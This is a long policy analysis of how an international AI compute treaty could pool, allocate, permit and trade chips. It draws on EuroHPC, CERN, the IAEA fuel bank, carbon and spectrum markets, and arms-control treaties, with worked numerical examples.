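The founders would have to decide who hosts the machines, who pays, who votes, how to ration computing time and which uses to ban. They would also need a way to stop a host from cutting off the other members. EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for Europe, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, have settled most of these questions. A reserve of nuclear fuel in Kazakhstan is the closest example of a guarantee against being cut off.

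### How EuroHPC divides machine time

EuroHPC is a partnership between the European Union and about 30 countries. Under the 2021 EU regulation that governs it, the EU gets a share of each supercomputer's time in proportion to what it paid, up to 50% for the largest machines and 35% for mid-range ones. The host country gets the rest, or divides it with any other countries that helped pay for the machine.

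Researchers across the Union and in associated countries can apply for the Union's share, and other scientists review their applications. Public-sector users pay nothing. Companies can buy time for commercial work at market prices, but only up to 20% of the Union's share, which is at most a tenth of the whole machine. The regulation favours civilian work, although the Union can demand immediate access for an emergency or for its own security and defence.

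The Union has half the votes on the governing board. For general questions, including the rules on access, the participating countries split the other half equally. When the board votes on buying a machine, each country's share of that half depends on how much it contributed to the machine, and the purchase needs 75% of all votes. The board cannot pass anything without the Union's support, and countries that together supplied more than half of the national contributions can also block a purchase.

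If a global pool gave computing time only to those who paid, poor countries would get very little. EuroHPC partly avoids this because the Union pays up to half the cost from a common budget and then gives away most of its computing time on merit. A compute treaty would need a common fund to do the same, and none exists.

Private investors could pay for larger centres, but they would want most of the computing time. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) extended EuroHPC to "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that consortia of companies and other organisations will build and run. The Union will pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match its contribution. If the Union and the participating countries each pay 17%, public bodies will control 34% of the computing time and the consortium the other 66%.

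### Why CERN separates payment from access

CERN's member states pay according to their national income. Germany contributes about a fifth of an annual budget of more than a billion Swiss francs, but it has one vote in the governing council, like every other member. Research groups propose experiments, and committees of scientists judge them on merit and feasibility, not on how much each country contributes. Groups from countries outside CERN, including the United States, can take part, and usually help pay for the detectors they use. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

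Merit review is easier to accept in particle physics than it would be for AI. Thousands of physicists can analyse the same particle collisions, so one group's success takes little from another, but two groups cannot use the same chip at the same time. Countries with experienced AI researchers would probably win most of the computing time, and a government would be less willing to pay for a centre if reviewers regularly gave the time to its rivals.

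Scientists who get access on merit can still lose it for political reasons. In 2024, CERN ended its cooperation with Russia over the war in Ukraine, affecting about 500 people at Russian institutes. Russia was not a member state, and CERN's council made the decision, not the host governments. A compute pool with both American and Chinese members would need rules on when a majority could expel a member.

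### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. A country that imports it may worry that suppliers will cut it off, and may build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civil nuclear programmes, created a fuel bank to give countries an alternative.

The Arms Control Association reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, pledged $50 million for the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank in 2006, on condition that others gave $100 million. The United States, the European Union, Norway, Kazakhstan, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates provided the rest. According to The Times of Central Asia, the $150 million should cover 20 years of operation. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, but it only opened in December 2019.

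The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA says is enough for one full core of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor or three reloads. A member can ask for some only under conditions set out by the IAEA:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to one of its power stations.
- It cannot buy the uranium on the market or get it from another state.
- It has a full inspection agreement with the IAEA, whose latest report found that it had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
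- The IAEA's board is not considering any problem with its inspections.

The country must pay the full cost of restocking the bank. It can use the uranium only to make fuel for a power station, and cannot enrich it further or pass it on without the IAEA's consent.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets the conditions. NTI, the nonprofit that pledged the first $50 million, describes the director general as a neutral third party who applies known criteria. This is fairer than leaving the decision to suppliers, but a rival government on the board could still use the last condition for political ends by raising a problem and keeping it open. *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), had listed clear eligibility rules and freedom from political manipulation among the qualities such schemes should have.

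The bank appears never to have supplied uranium to anyone. According to the plant that stores it, nobody has requested any since the bank opened (*IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, The Astana Times). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan still put the stock at about 90 tonnes in May 2026.

This doesn't mean the bank has failed, since countries have been able to buy fuel elsewhere and the IAEA designed the bank not to compete with the market. But nobody knows whether it would deliver in a political crisis, or whether it has persuaded any country not to enrich uranium. Kazakhstan itself is planning a separate reserve for its own use, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026). Kazakhstan is a major uranium producer with its first modern nuclear power station on the way, so it may want a reserve for reasons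 unrelated to the bank.

A similar guarantee for compute would help a country such as Malaysia if its chip supplier cut it off. It would do little for Tuvalu, which has no large data centre to keep running and could not afford to restock the reserve. Countries with little compute need regular access more than protection against a cutoff.

Compute is also harder to store than uranium. Chips left in a warehouse become outdated, and nobody can save unused computing time. A compute reserve would therefore work better as a running centre whose regular users agree to stop when a member in trouble needs the machines. UNIDIR argues that nuclear fuel guarantees should cover finished fuel as well as enriched uranium. Similarly, time on a working machine is more useful to a country without engineers than a delivery of chips.

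### What stops a host from cutting members off

EuroHPC's contracts require each host to give users the access they are due and to submit an annual audit report on how access time is used. The Court of Justice of the European Union settles disputes. This arrangement works because the hosts are in EU countries that accept the court's authority. The United States and China are unlikely to accept any court's authority over chips they consider vital to their security.

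The fuel bank relies more on ownership. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*, the IAEA owns and controls it, while Kazakhstan operates it under Kazakh safety and security laws. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA also needed an agreement with Russia to move uranium across Russian territory. A computing centre would depend on other countries for data links and replacement chips, so governments other than the host's could also shut it down.

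Joint ownership gives the other owners little protection if a host government decides to seize the machines. Suppose the treaty put 10 of the 100 illustrative units in one small neutral country. If its government seized them, it would have about as much compute as China. Spreading the units across five countries, with two in each, would limit the damage from a seizure, but any host could still gain by seizing its site.

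Founders could remove most of that temptation by letting each country host no more compute than it was entitled to use. If a country had two units' worth of time and hosted two units, it would get no extra compute by seizing them. But this rule conflicts with the wish for neutral hosts. Singapore might be acceptable to both the United States and China, but its share of the time would be tiny, so it would gain a lot by seizing the compute it hosted. Compute in a neutral country would need stronger controls, such as chips that stop working unless the other members regularly approve their use.

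### Dividing ten pooled units

Suppose the five parties in the illustrative world each put a tenth of their present holdings into a pool. The United States would contribute 7.2 units, China 1, the European Union 0.5, India 0.2 and the rest of the world 1.1. The table shows how many units of the pool's time each party would get under different rules.

| How the pool divides time | United States | China | European Union | India | Rest of world |
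|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By chips contributed | 7.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| By money, if each paid according to GDP | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| By population | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| By merit review | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Half by population, half by merit | 1.95 | 2.1 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 3.55 |

The merit figures are a guess, since nobody can know in advance which applications reviewers would choose.

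If computing time is allocated in proportion to the chips contributed, all members get back what they put in. The pool might still be useful for large jobs, but it would redistribute nothing. India would gain most from a population rule, which would give it a total of 3.6 units, including the 1.8 it kept at home, up from 2 originally. Under merit review, its total would be only 2.3.

A population rule also assumes that every country has people ready to use its time. Dividing half the computing time by population and half by merit would guarantee poorer countries a share and give the rest to users with good projects. If a country couldn't use its guaranteed share one year, reviewers could award that time to someone else, and the country would get its share back the next year.

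The United States would lose under every rule except the first. With the half-and-half rule, it could use 66.75 units instead of 72, while China would go from 10 to 11.1. The American lead would fall from 7.2:1 to about 6:1. If that was unacceptable, the two governments could keep the time each had contributed and leave the other 1.8 units to everyone else, but the pool would then do very little for poorer countries. The United States could instead give up some time on condition that it went to countries with little compute, not to China.

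### One project with the right to exceed the limit

A shared centre gives its members ordinary computing time, and its users have to obey the same rules as anyone else. To enforce those rules, operators would have to check what large jobs would do before letting them run. One unit of H100s running at 40% of its top speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit on training runs in several proposals, in about three and a half hours.

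Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a joint international project with a very different purpose. It would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a training limit, which they suggest setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. MAGIC's own chips could still count towards a cap on the world's total supply, since its special right would be to run larger training jobs.

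People confuse jointly owned centres that give states computing power with the project proposed in the MAGIC paper, partly because both involve states sharing a computing centre. The project's main purpose is to keep dangerous research in one highly secure place, though the MAGIC paper suggests in a footnote that it could also offer computing power remotely through a "compute bank". Most member states would not get to use the machines or see the internal research, but they would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments, and later some of the profits.

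*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a narrower joint project led by the United States and its allies, with companies as partners. Access to advanced chips would encourage countries to join. Belfield argues that the project could be safer and more legitimate than those run by technology companies or individual states. Unlike MAGIC, it would begin with one group of allies, so China might see it as a way to extend the American lead.

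Critics object that an exempt project recreates the danger the limit was meant to prevent, because a system above the limit that nobody knows how to control is just as dangerous whether a company or an international body builds it. They add that if systems above the limit are safe, other countries will want to build them too, and will ask why only one project may do so.

Hausenloy and colleagues would reply that MAGIC could work much more carefully because it would have no competitors. It would begin by building systems no more capable than existing ones, using designs that its researchers could understand and prove safe. It would then move slowly to more capable systems, and stop if it could not prove them safe.

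This answers the part of the objection about racing, since a monopoly has less reason to skip tests than a company that expects a rival to release a system next month. The rest of the reply depends on a proof of safety that nobody yet knows how to produce. Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence for the safer designs they have in mind. They also warn that leaked methods from MAGIC could make existing models much more capable.

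The host country would also have a strong incentive to seize an exempt project. Member governments that had given up their own advanced research might press the project to move faster, even if it had no rival. If negotiators still wanted one, they could start it below the training limit and require a separate vote before each larger training run, with both the United States and China able to veto it. The treaty Miotti drafted in the same year avoids these problems by leaving out MAGIC, so its limit applies to everyone.

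## Dividing a national quota among firms, government and researchers

Once a state has a quota, its government has to decide who inside the country may hold the chips. It would issue permits, each allowing a company or public body to make, buy or run a stated amount of compute. Under the 50/25/25 formula, the United States would have a quota of 43.5 units but already holds 72, so some owners would not get permits for everything they have.

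If companies would pay $1,000 a year for permission to run one extra chip, the illustrative price used earlier for leases, permits for 43.5 units would be worth about $8.8 billion a year. Economists call this scarcity value because it exists only while the cap keeps chips scarce. A government could issue the permits in four main ways, which differ mostly in who gets that money.

| Method | Who gains most | Who gets the scarcity value | How applicants could game it |
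|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering (free, by past holdings) | Companies that already own many chips | Those companies | Buy or keep chips to build up a record |
| Benchmarking (free, by output at a standard efficiency) | Efficient companies with many users | Companies, especially efficient ones | Inflate their output |
| Auction | Companies that can pay most | The government | Collude, use front companies or buy permits to block rivals |
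| Administrative priority (officials choose) | Uses that ministers favour | Whoever the officials choose | Lobby, or relabel ordinary work as urgent |

### Free permits for existing owners

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives the usual grandfathering formula from carbon markets as Aᵢ = γ × Hᵢ, where Aᵢ is the number of permits company i receives, Hᵢ is its past use, and γ is a fraction that the government lowers over time. To fit 72 units of past use into a quota of 43.5, γ would have to be about 0.6, so a company that had used 20 units would get permits for about 12.

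That company might still end up richer. If the cap doubled the rental price of chips, its 12 units would bring in about 20% more revenue than the original 20, and it would use less electricity.

Something similar happened in Europe's carbon market. When it opened in 2005, governments gave power companies nearly all their emission allowances free. Burning coal used up allowances that the companies could have sold, so they treated the market price of an allowance as a cost and raised electricity prices to cover it. The economists Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated in 2006 that German and Dutch generators passed on 60–100% of this cost to customers. The companies made billions of euros in windfall profits. Since 2013, most power companies have had to buy their allowances.

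Companies also have a reason to keep unneeded equipment running if their future permits depend on recent use. Under the European rules from 2013, a factory lost half its free allowances if its output fell below half its historical level. Some cement makers shifted production between plants to keep each one above the threshold.

Airport slots, permissions to take off or land at a set time, show how long a free allocation can last. At busy European airports, an airline that uses a slot at least 80% of the time keeps it for the next equivalent season, and airlines have flown nearly empty planes to meet that target. Half of any new or returned slots must go to new entrants if they ask for them, but incumbents rarely return good slots, so there are few to redistribute at the busiest airports. The parent company of British Airways still has about half the slots at London Heathrow. In 2016, Oman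 Air reportedly paid $75 million for one pair of Heathrow slots, although the airport's coordinator charges nothing for them.

A government that wanted new AI companies to get permits would have to reserve some from the start instead of waiting for incumbents to give theirs up.

### Free permits for efficient companies

Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking, and propose this formula for AI companies:

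Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

Aᵢ is the electrical power that company i may use in a year. Oᵢ is its output, measured by the arithmetic operations it performs to serve users. B is the benchmark, the power each operation should need. Cᵢ is an assistance factor, normally 1, which a regulator could raise for a company that uses clean energy or lower for one that abuses a monopoly.

Suppose two companies each run 100 batches of computing. Company A needs 0.8 megawatts per batch and Company B needs 1.2. The regulator sets the benchmark at 0.9 and gives both an assistance factor of 1.

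| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed | 80 MW | 120 MW |
| Free allowance | 90 MW | 90 MW |
| Surplus or shortfall | +10 MW | −30 MW |

Company A can sell its surplus to Company B, but Company B must still save 20 megawatts by computing less or using more efficient chips. If the regulator had divided the same 180 megawatts in proportion to past power use, Company B would have received 108 megawatts despite being less efficient, and Company A only 72.

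The formula limits the power companies can use for each operation without buying more permits, but it does not limit the total. If both companies doubled their output, their free allowances would also double, to 360 megawatts. The formula leaves out training because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all AI computing would damage research. They designed the system to save energy and help small, efficient companies compete, not to enforce a treaty. They would issue permits free so that companies don't move abroad.

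A government could make the formula fit a treaty quota by scaling every allowance down by the same percentage. But a single benchmark for all companies would then cancel out, so each company's share would depend only on its output and assistance factor. If the quota was in H100-equivalents, this would be close to grandfathering, since companies with more chips usually perform more operations. It would also reward waste, because a company that answered a simple question with a needlessly large model would receive more permits than a rival that used a small one. Universities would get almost nothing because they serve few users.

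Bornstein and Bedi offer a proof that companies would compute less under their system of tradable permits. Without permits, a company in their model performs (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations, where a is the cost of an operation and k describes how quickly extra computing improves performance. If a permit for one operation trades at price b, the amount falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), because each operation uses a permit the company could have sold. If k is 1 and the permit price equals a, the company computes about 29% less.

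The number of free permits doesn't appear in either expression. In this model, free permits raise a company's profits without changing how much it computes, which is also why free allowances produced windfalls in Europe. But the proof assumes that each company's allowance is fixed, while the proposal ties it to output. If the regulator kept updating the output figures, a company exactly at the benchmark would eventually earn back a permit for every extra operation and would have much less reason to reduce its computing.

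### Selling permits

Auctioning the quota would give its scarcity value to the public. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) cites the radio spectrum auctions of the 1990s as a precedent for a market in compute. Those auctions also show how bidders behave when licences are limited.

Bidders may collude without speaking to each other. In a German spectrum auction in 1999, each new bid had to be at least 10% higher than the last. Mannesmann bid 18.18 million marks per megahertz on half the blocks and 20 million on the rest. Its rival T-Mobile noticed that 18.18 plus 10% is almost exactly 20, and took this as an offer to split the licences evenly at that price. It bid 20 million on the cheaper half, and the auction ended. Secret bids would make such signals harder to send.

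A dominant company may also pay more for a permit than it could earn by using it, because the purchase keeps a rival out. Governments have tried to prevent this by setting licences aside for newcomers, with mixed results:

- In 2000, Britain reserved the largest of its five 3G licences for a new entrant. The winner became the mobile network Three, which stayed independent of the older British networks until it merged with Vodafone's British business in 2025.
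- In 2008, Canada reserved 40 of the 105 megahertz on sale. Several newcomers entered the market, but by 2016 other companies had bought three of them.
- In 1996, the United States reserved licences for small businesses and let them pay in instalments. One of them, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion and went bankrupt, and its frequencies lay unused for years while courts decided who owned them.

Set-asides also attract front companies. In an American auction that ended in 2015, two small bidders claimed $3.3 billion in small-business discounts, although the satellite company Dish owned 85% of each. The regulator refused the discounts.

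With a limit on holdings, regulators don't have to decide who counts as a newcomer. For its 2018 and 2021 auctions, Britain barred any mobile operator from holding more than about 37% of the available spectrum. A 25% limit on compute permits would guarantee at least four holders in each country, but only if regulators also counted chips that a company controlled through subsidiaries or long leases. In a small country, the same limit could leave nobody with enough chips for a useful cluster.

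### Plan A's auction and dividend

Plan A includes an auction of permits to build compute and robots. Countries would cap production, sell permits to the highest bidder and let companies trade them freely, according to the terms quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). The chips themselves would be harder to trade, because buyers would have to register, accept inspections and get permission before reselling any, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

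Most of the revenue would go to citizens. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* reports that every American adult would receive a "Citizen's Dividend" of $45,000 in 2032, rising to $1 million by 2035. The United States would also pay an average of $1,200 a year to each of about four billion adults in other countries, excluding China, which would have its own AI boom. Astral Codex Ten gives different figures, starting at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices.

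These sums depend on extraordinary growth. A comment on *AI 2040* quotes a footnote from the plan in which the world economy grows roughly 200-fold in the 2030s. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, say that only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37. Mowshowitz considers the economic projections too optimistic but thinks the plan could still work if the economic effects were much smaller.

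The dividend would probably be tiny under a fixed cap. In the 100-unit example, $8.8 billion a year would give each American adult about $33. To pay each adult $25,000, the government would have to charge about $750,000 a year for permission to run each chip.

Growiec and colleagues consider Plan A's scheme equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies would have to pay before they built anything. But a small group would still own the chips. The government could spread both ownership and income by giving everyone a stake in the capital instead.

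In their model, once AI can do all essential work, almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. If the government takes a fraction τ of that income and shares it equally, the variance of incomes, a measure of inequality, is multiplied by (1 − τ)². Taking half would reduce the variance by three-quarters. They expect a tax on AI software to do little in the long run, because software would become abundant while hardware stayed scarce.

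Comparing permits to a tax is useful but inexact, because legislators choose a tax rate, while the price of a permit depends on how tight the cap is. A loose cap would raise almost no revenue. If only new chips needed permits, owners of existing chips could also charge higher rents without paying for permits. A government could fix this by requiring a yearly permit for every chip.

A forum post, *cap and trade question ai 2040*, argues that high permit prices would drive some developers into secret laboratories. One reply suggests that they might give up instead. The poster answers that the rewards of advanced AI are too large for everyone to give up. That is plausible, but the same rewards would tempt people to cheat under any of the four methods.

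An auction to the highest bidder could also leave most permits with a few companies. Plan A nonetheless forecasts that about ten companies will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten. That forecast depends on other parts of the plan, including a common ceiling on companies' compute, published algorithms and a share of compute for smaller powers.

### Permits that officials assign

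Governments would probably assign some permits directly, since hospitals and universities could rarely outbid technology companies. The United States rationed materials this way in the Second World War. At first, officials gave military orders priority ratings, but so many received the top rating that it did little to show which to fill first. In late 1942 they announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each agency a fixed amount of steel, copper and aluminium to divide among its contractors. A ministry allocating compute would have the same problem if it ranked uses without also fixing how many chips each could have.

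Charging public bodies for permits might discourage them from exaggerating their needs. Britain's Ministry of Defence pays fees for much of its radio spectrum, which gives it a reason to release frequencies it doesn't need. In 2018 the government auctioned some frequencies that the ministry had given up. Fees would be less effective for an agency whose budget rises automatically to cover them.

### Military and security agencies

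Armed forces and intelligence agencies would want chips to analyse surveillance data, defend networks, plan operations and design weapons. Some of their machines are publicly known, including El Capitan, a supercomputer in California used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. It has about 44,500 AMD processors, each with roughly the TPP of an H100, so it would use about 0.2 units of the American quota.

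Other military use is harder to count because agencies rent computing from private companies. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. If the cloud companies' permits covered the chips used for this work, the official military share would understate actual military use. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can also require companies to fill defence orders first, so it could claim more compute in an emergency without having reserved it.

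Governments would be reluctant to declare chips at secret sites and might ask for an exemption. Such an exemption has a precedent in the 1997 Kyoto climate negotiations, where the United States got emissions from some multilateral military operations left out of national totals. Exempting a tenth of present American compute would cover 7.2 units, equal to nearly three-quarters of all the compute China holds.

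Counting military chips while keeping what they run secret would be safer. Factory records would show how many chips a government had received, and inspectors could count sealed racks without seeing what ran on them. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows something similar, called managed access, which lets a state cover sensitive equipment during an inspection. These counts would be enough to check a quota, but they would not show whether the military was training a dangerous AI system.

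Some chips would probably stay hidden anyway. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects that both the American and Chinese governments could build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders have. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A assumes that China hides 1.5% of its compute to train a dangerous military AI, and calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In the 100-unit example, that share is about 30,000 chips, and a legal exemption could cover many times more.

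### What public researchers have now

Public research programmes are small compared with the largest companies. These are approximate figures for the main systems in 2025:

| | Main public systems | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Frontier and Aurora | 101,000 |
| European Union | JUPITER, Leonardo, LUMI and MareNostrum 5 | 54,000 |
| India | IndiaAI Mission | 38,000 |
| Britain | Isambard-AI and Dawn | 6,500 |

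Together they have about 200,000 chips, or roughly one of the 100 illustrative units, and many of them are slower than an H100. Researchers also share the chips with other users. The US Energy Department's Frontier and Aurora run scientific simulations much of the time. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the US government started in 2024, mostly gives academics time on machines that agencies and companies already own. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced a much larger system, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

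The European machines belong to EuroHPC, the partnership described earlier. In India's programme, private companies own the chips and the government subsidises the price for startups, researchers and students. The programme gave one startup, Sarvam AI, access to 4,096 H100s to build an Indian language model. If a treaty reserved permits for research, India would have to decide whether a subsidised company counted as a researcher, and other companies would have good reason to seek the same status. Requiring users of the research share to publish their results would discourage some of these companies.

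Researchers would benefit greatly from a reserve of even 1% of the national quota. For an American quota of 43.5 units, that is about 88,000 chips, which would cost roughly $2.7 billion at H100 prices. Universities could not pay that from their ordinary budgets. But if the government auctioned the other 99% of its permits at $1,000 a chip, less than a third of one year's revenue would cover the purchase, and the rest could go to electricity, staff or a dividend.

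## Deciding whether quotas and permits can be traded

Once a government has issued permits, some holders will want more and others will have some to spare. The government could let them trade, and states could also trade parts of their national quotas. Economists favour trade because it moves permits to the holders who value them most. Trade between states has an added drawback, because a sale of compute can change the balance of power.

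### How trade works

Suppose two companies, A and B, share 100 permits. A values its next permit at $100 minus $1 for every permit it holds, and B at $60 minus $1 for every permit it holds. If each starts with 50, A would pay up to $50 for another permit, while B would lose only about $10 by giving one up. Both can gain by trading until they value the next permit equally, which happens when A has 70 and B has 30, because 100 − 70 and 60 − 30 both equal 30. In a competitive market, the price is also $30.

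The companies reach this split wherever they start, but the starting split decides who pays whom:

| Starting split (A / B) | Split after trade | Payment | A's final position | B's final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 70 / 30 | B pays A $900 | $5,450 | $450 |
| 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 | None | $4,550 | $1,350 |
| 50 / 50 | 70 / 30 | A pays B $600 | $3,950 | $1,950 |
| 40 / 60 | 70 / 30 | A pays B $900 | $3,650 | $2,250 |

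The last two columns give the value of each company's permits, adjusted for the payment. The two values always add up to $5,900. Without trade, an equal split would be worth only $5,500.

Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, proved for pollution permits in general that trading leads to the same least-cost outcome however the permits are first allocated. Hahn and Stavins (2010), in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, call this the independence property and explain that politicians like it because a government can use permits to win support without making the policy more expensive. In 1990 the US Congress gave extra sulphur dioxide allowances to power companies in Ohio, which won over the Ohio senator John Glenn. Negotiators of a compute treaty could give a reluctant state a generous quota that it could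 sell.

The best test of whether companies that receive more permits end up using more comes from RECLAIM, a market for air-pollution permits that opened in the Los Angeles area in 1994. Regulators had randomly divided companies into two groups, whose permit allocations fell at different times of year. Researchers used this random split to look for an effect and found none that was statistically significant. A study of Spanish companies in the European carbon market also found no sign that free allowances affected how much the companies produced.

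### When one holder can move the price

Montgomery's result holds only if buyers and sellers cannot influence the price, finding a trading partner costs little, and everyone tries to keep costs down. Hahn's 1982 working paper *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, published in a journal in 1984, examines what happens when one company is large enough to influence the price.

Suppose company A starts with all 100 permits, and B is hundreds of small companies that accept whatever price they see. If A sells s permits, the small companies will pay 60 − s dollars for each. Every extra sale lowers the price of all the others, so it adds only 60 − 2s dollars to A's income, while the permit A gives up is worth s dollars to it. A therefore sells 20 permits, where both figures equal $20, at $40 each, and keeps 80 instead of 70.

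If A starts with 40 permits, it holds back as a buyer instead, buying 20 at $20 each and ending up with 60. The starting split now affects the final one, and a ninth of the possible gain from trade is lost in both cases. Only a starting split of 70/30 would avoid the loss, and regulators would need to know what permits were worth to each company to find that split.

AI compute is much more concentrated than allowances are in most carbon markets. The largest company in the European market's first phase received less than 6% of the allowances, while five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. But concentration does not always lead to manipulation. Hahn and Stavins report that the four largest companies in the American sulphur dioxide market received 43% of the allowances, and that researchers found no evidence of manipulation between 1995 and 1999.

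AI companies may have a stronger motive than those power companies, because they compete for the same customers and could buy permits to keep rivals out, as they could in an auction. Montero's *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (2009) extends Hahn's model to markets with two or more large firms. Bornstein and Bedi's model of an AI permit market leaves out market power, because it assumes that every company can buy or sell at a fixed price.

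The American market in permits to make ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was closer to the chip industry in how concentrated it was. DuPont had 49% of domestic production, and together with Allied Signal it had 75%. Regulators considered also giving permits to importers, to weaken the two companies' control over the price, but decided against it to keep administration simple. Nobody has established whether the two companies took advantage of that control.

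### Three kinds of trade

Trade between companies in the same country leaves the national quota unchanged. If Microsoft buys permits from Oracle and both use them in the United States, China has no reason to object. The main danger is that a few companies buy up most of the permits.

If an American company can buy Indian permits and use them in Texas, part of India's national quota moves to the United States with the permits. The two governments could instead make each permit valid only in the country that issued it, so the American company would have to put its chips in India. This would fit a treaty that counts chips by location, and India would keep some control because it could shut the site down. The European carbon market let companies trade across borders from the start, but its members shared a legal system and were not trying to limit each other's power.

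States could also trade quotas directly. Under the 50/25/25 formula, the United States would hold 28.5 units more than its quota of 43.5, while the other four parties would together have 28.5 units of quota to spare. If the United States bought all the spare quota, it would not have to shut down any chips, and the treaty would not redistribute any compute. At the illustrative price of $1,000 per chip per year, the United States would pay about $5.8 billion a year, of which India would receive about $900 million.

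That might suit a government that mainly wants income. It would appeal much less to China, which might have signed because the formula would cut the American lead from 7.2:1 to 3.2:1. Even if China refused to sell and filled its own quota, the United States could buy 25 units from everyone else and keep a lead of about 5:1.

In practice, states may not trade as efficiently as companies. Hahn and Stavins point out that a government may care more about domestic industry than costs, may not know what its own permits are worth, and can refuse to comply because it is sovereign. A large state could also push prices up or down through taxes and subsidies, or encourage its companies to coordinate their trades.

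### What the price of a national quota leaves out

Suppose India sells five units to the United States. The compute is worth six points to the United States and four to India, so both gain at any price between four and six points. But China loses half a point for every unit its rival gains, as in one version of the bargaining example. China therefore loses 2.5 points from the sale, more than the two points the United States and India gain together.

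If India sold part of its quota to the United States, the sale could harm China, which has no part in the deal. Economists call this an externality. China could in theory pay India not to sell, but India could then demand money by threatening sales it never intended to make. Other sales could benefit China, which might welcome a transfer from the United States to India.

Carbon trading does not have this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a company emits it. Evidence that carbon markets work is therefore weak evidence that states could safely trade compute.

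Article XVIII of the Washington Naval Treaty barred each power from giving, selling or otherwise transferring a warship if it could then join any foreign navy, including the navies of countries outside the treaty (*Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, as published by Britain, 1924). The treaty also had no procedure for selling a tonnage allowance.

Shipyards could still build new warships for countries outside the treaty, provided the ships met its limits on size and guns and the shipyards' government told the other powers. The treaty also barred a power at war from using a warship that its yards were building for another country, as Britain had done with two Ottoman battleships in 1914. A similar rule in a compute treaty could forbid a chipmaking state from seizing chips that another country had ordered.

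Later naval negotiators allowed some transfers of tonnage, but only within each navy. The 1930 London treaty, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let the United States, Britain and Japan move tonnage between destroyers and light cruisers, up to 10% of the allowance for the type receiving it. The United States could therefore add up to 15,000 tons of destroyers by giving up the same tonnage of light cruisers.

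The 1990 *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other weapons for two groups of states, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and each group divided its total among its members. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a state could change its own maximum with 90 days' notice if the group's total stayed within the limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, an analysis of the treaty, adds that a state that wanted a higher maximum had to work this out with the other members of its group.

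The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe let states transfer quotas only within their own bloc, which protected the balance between the blocs while letting allies adjust. A compute treaty could similarly let the United States trade with Britain but not with a neutral state. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and several of its members later joined NATO, so the 1990 treaty's groups no longer matched the alliances. India and many other countries would probably refuse to join either group in a compute treaty.

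States have also transferred production quotas for CFCs. The original *Montreal Protocol* allowed this only if at least one of the two countries had made less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986. The amended text, *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), lets any country transfer part of its production quota for one or more set periods, provided the combined total stays within the limits. Both countries must notify the protocol's secretariat of the terms. The protocol's text therefore did allow trade between countries, although Hahn and Stavins state that it did not. This was easier to accept than a sale of compute would be, because CFCs do the same damage whichever country makes them.

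### Evidence from carbon and fishing quotas

When the European carbon market opened in 2005, governments issued more allowances than companies needed. This became clear when the first audited figures came out in April 2006, and the price fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks. Companies could not save allowances for the next phase, so the price was close to zero by the end of 2007.

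The second phase of the EU's carbon market let companies save unused allowances, but a recession then cut emissions. By 2013 the market had a surplus of about two billion allowances, roughly a year's emissions, and the price sometimes fell below €5. Regulators delayed auctions and, from 2019, moved part of the surplus into a reserve each year. The price briefly passed €100 in 2023.

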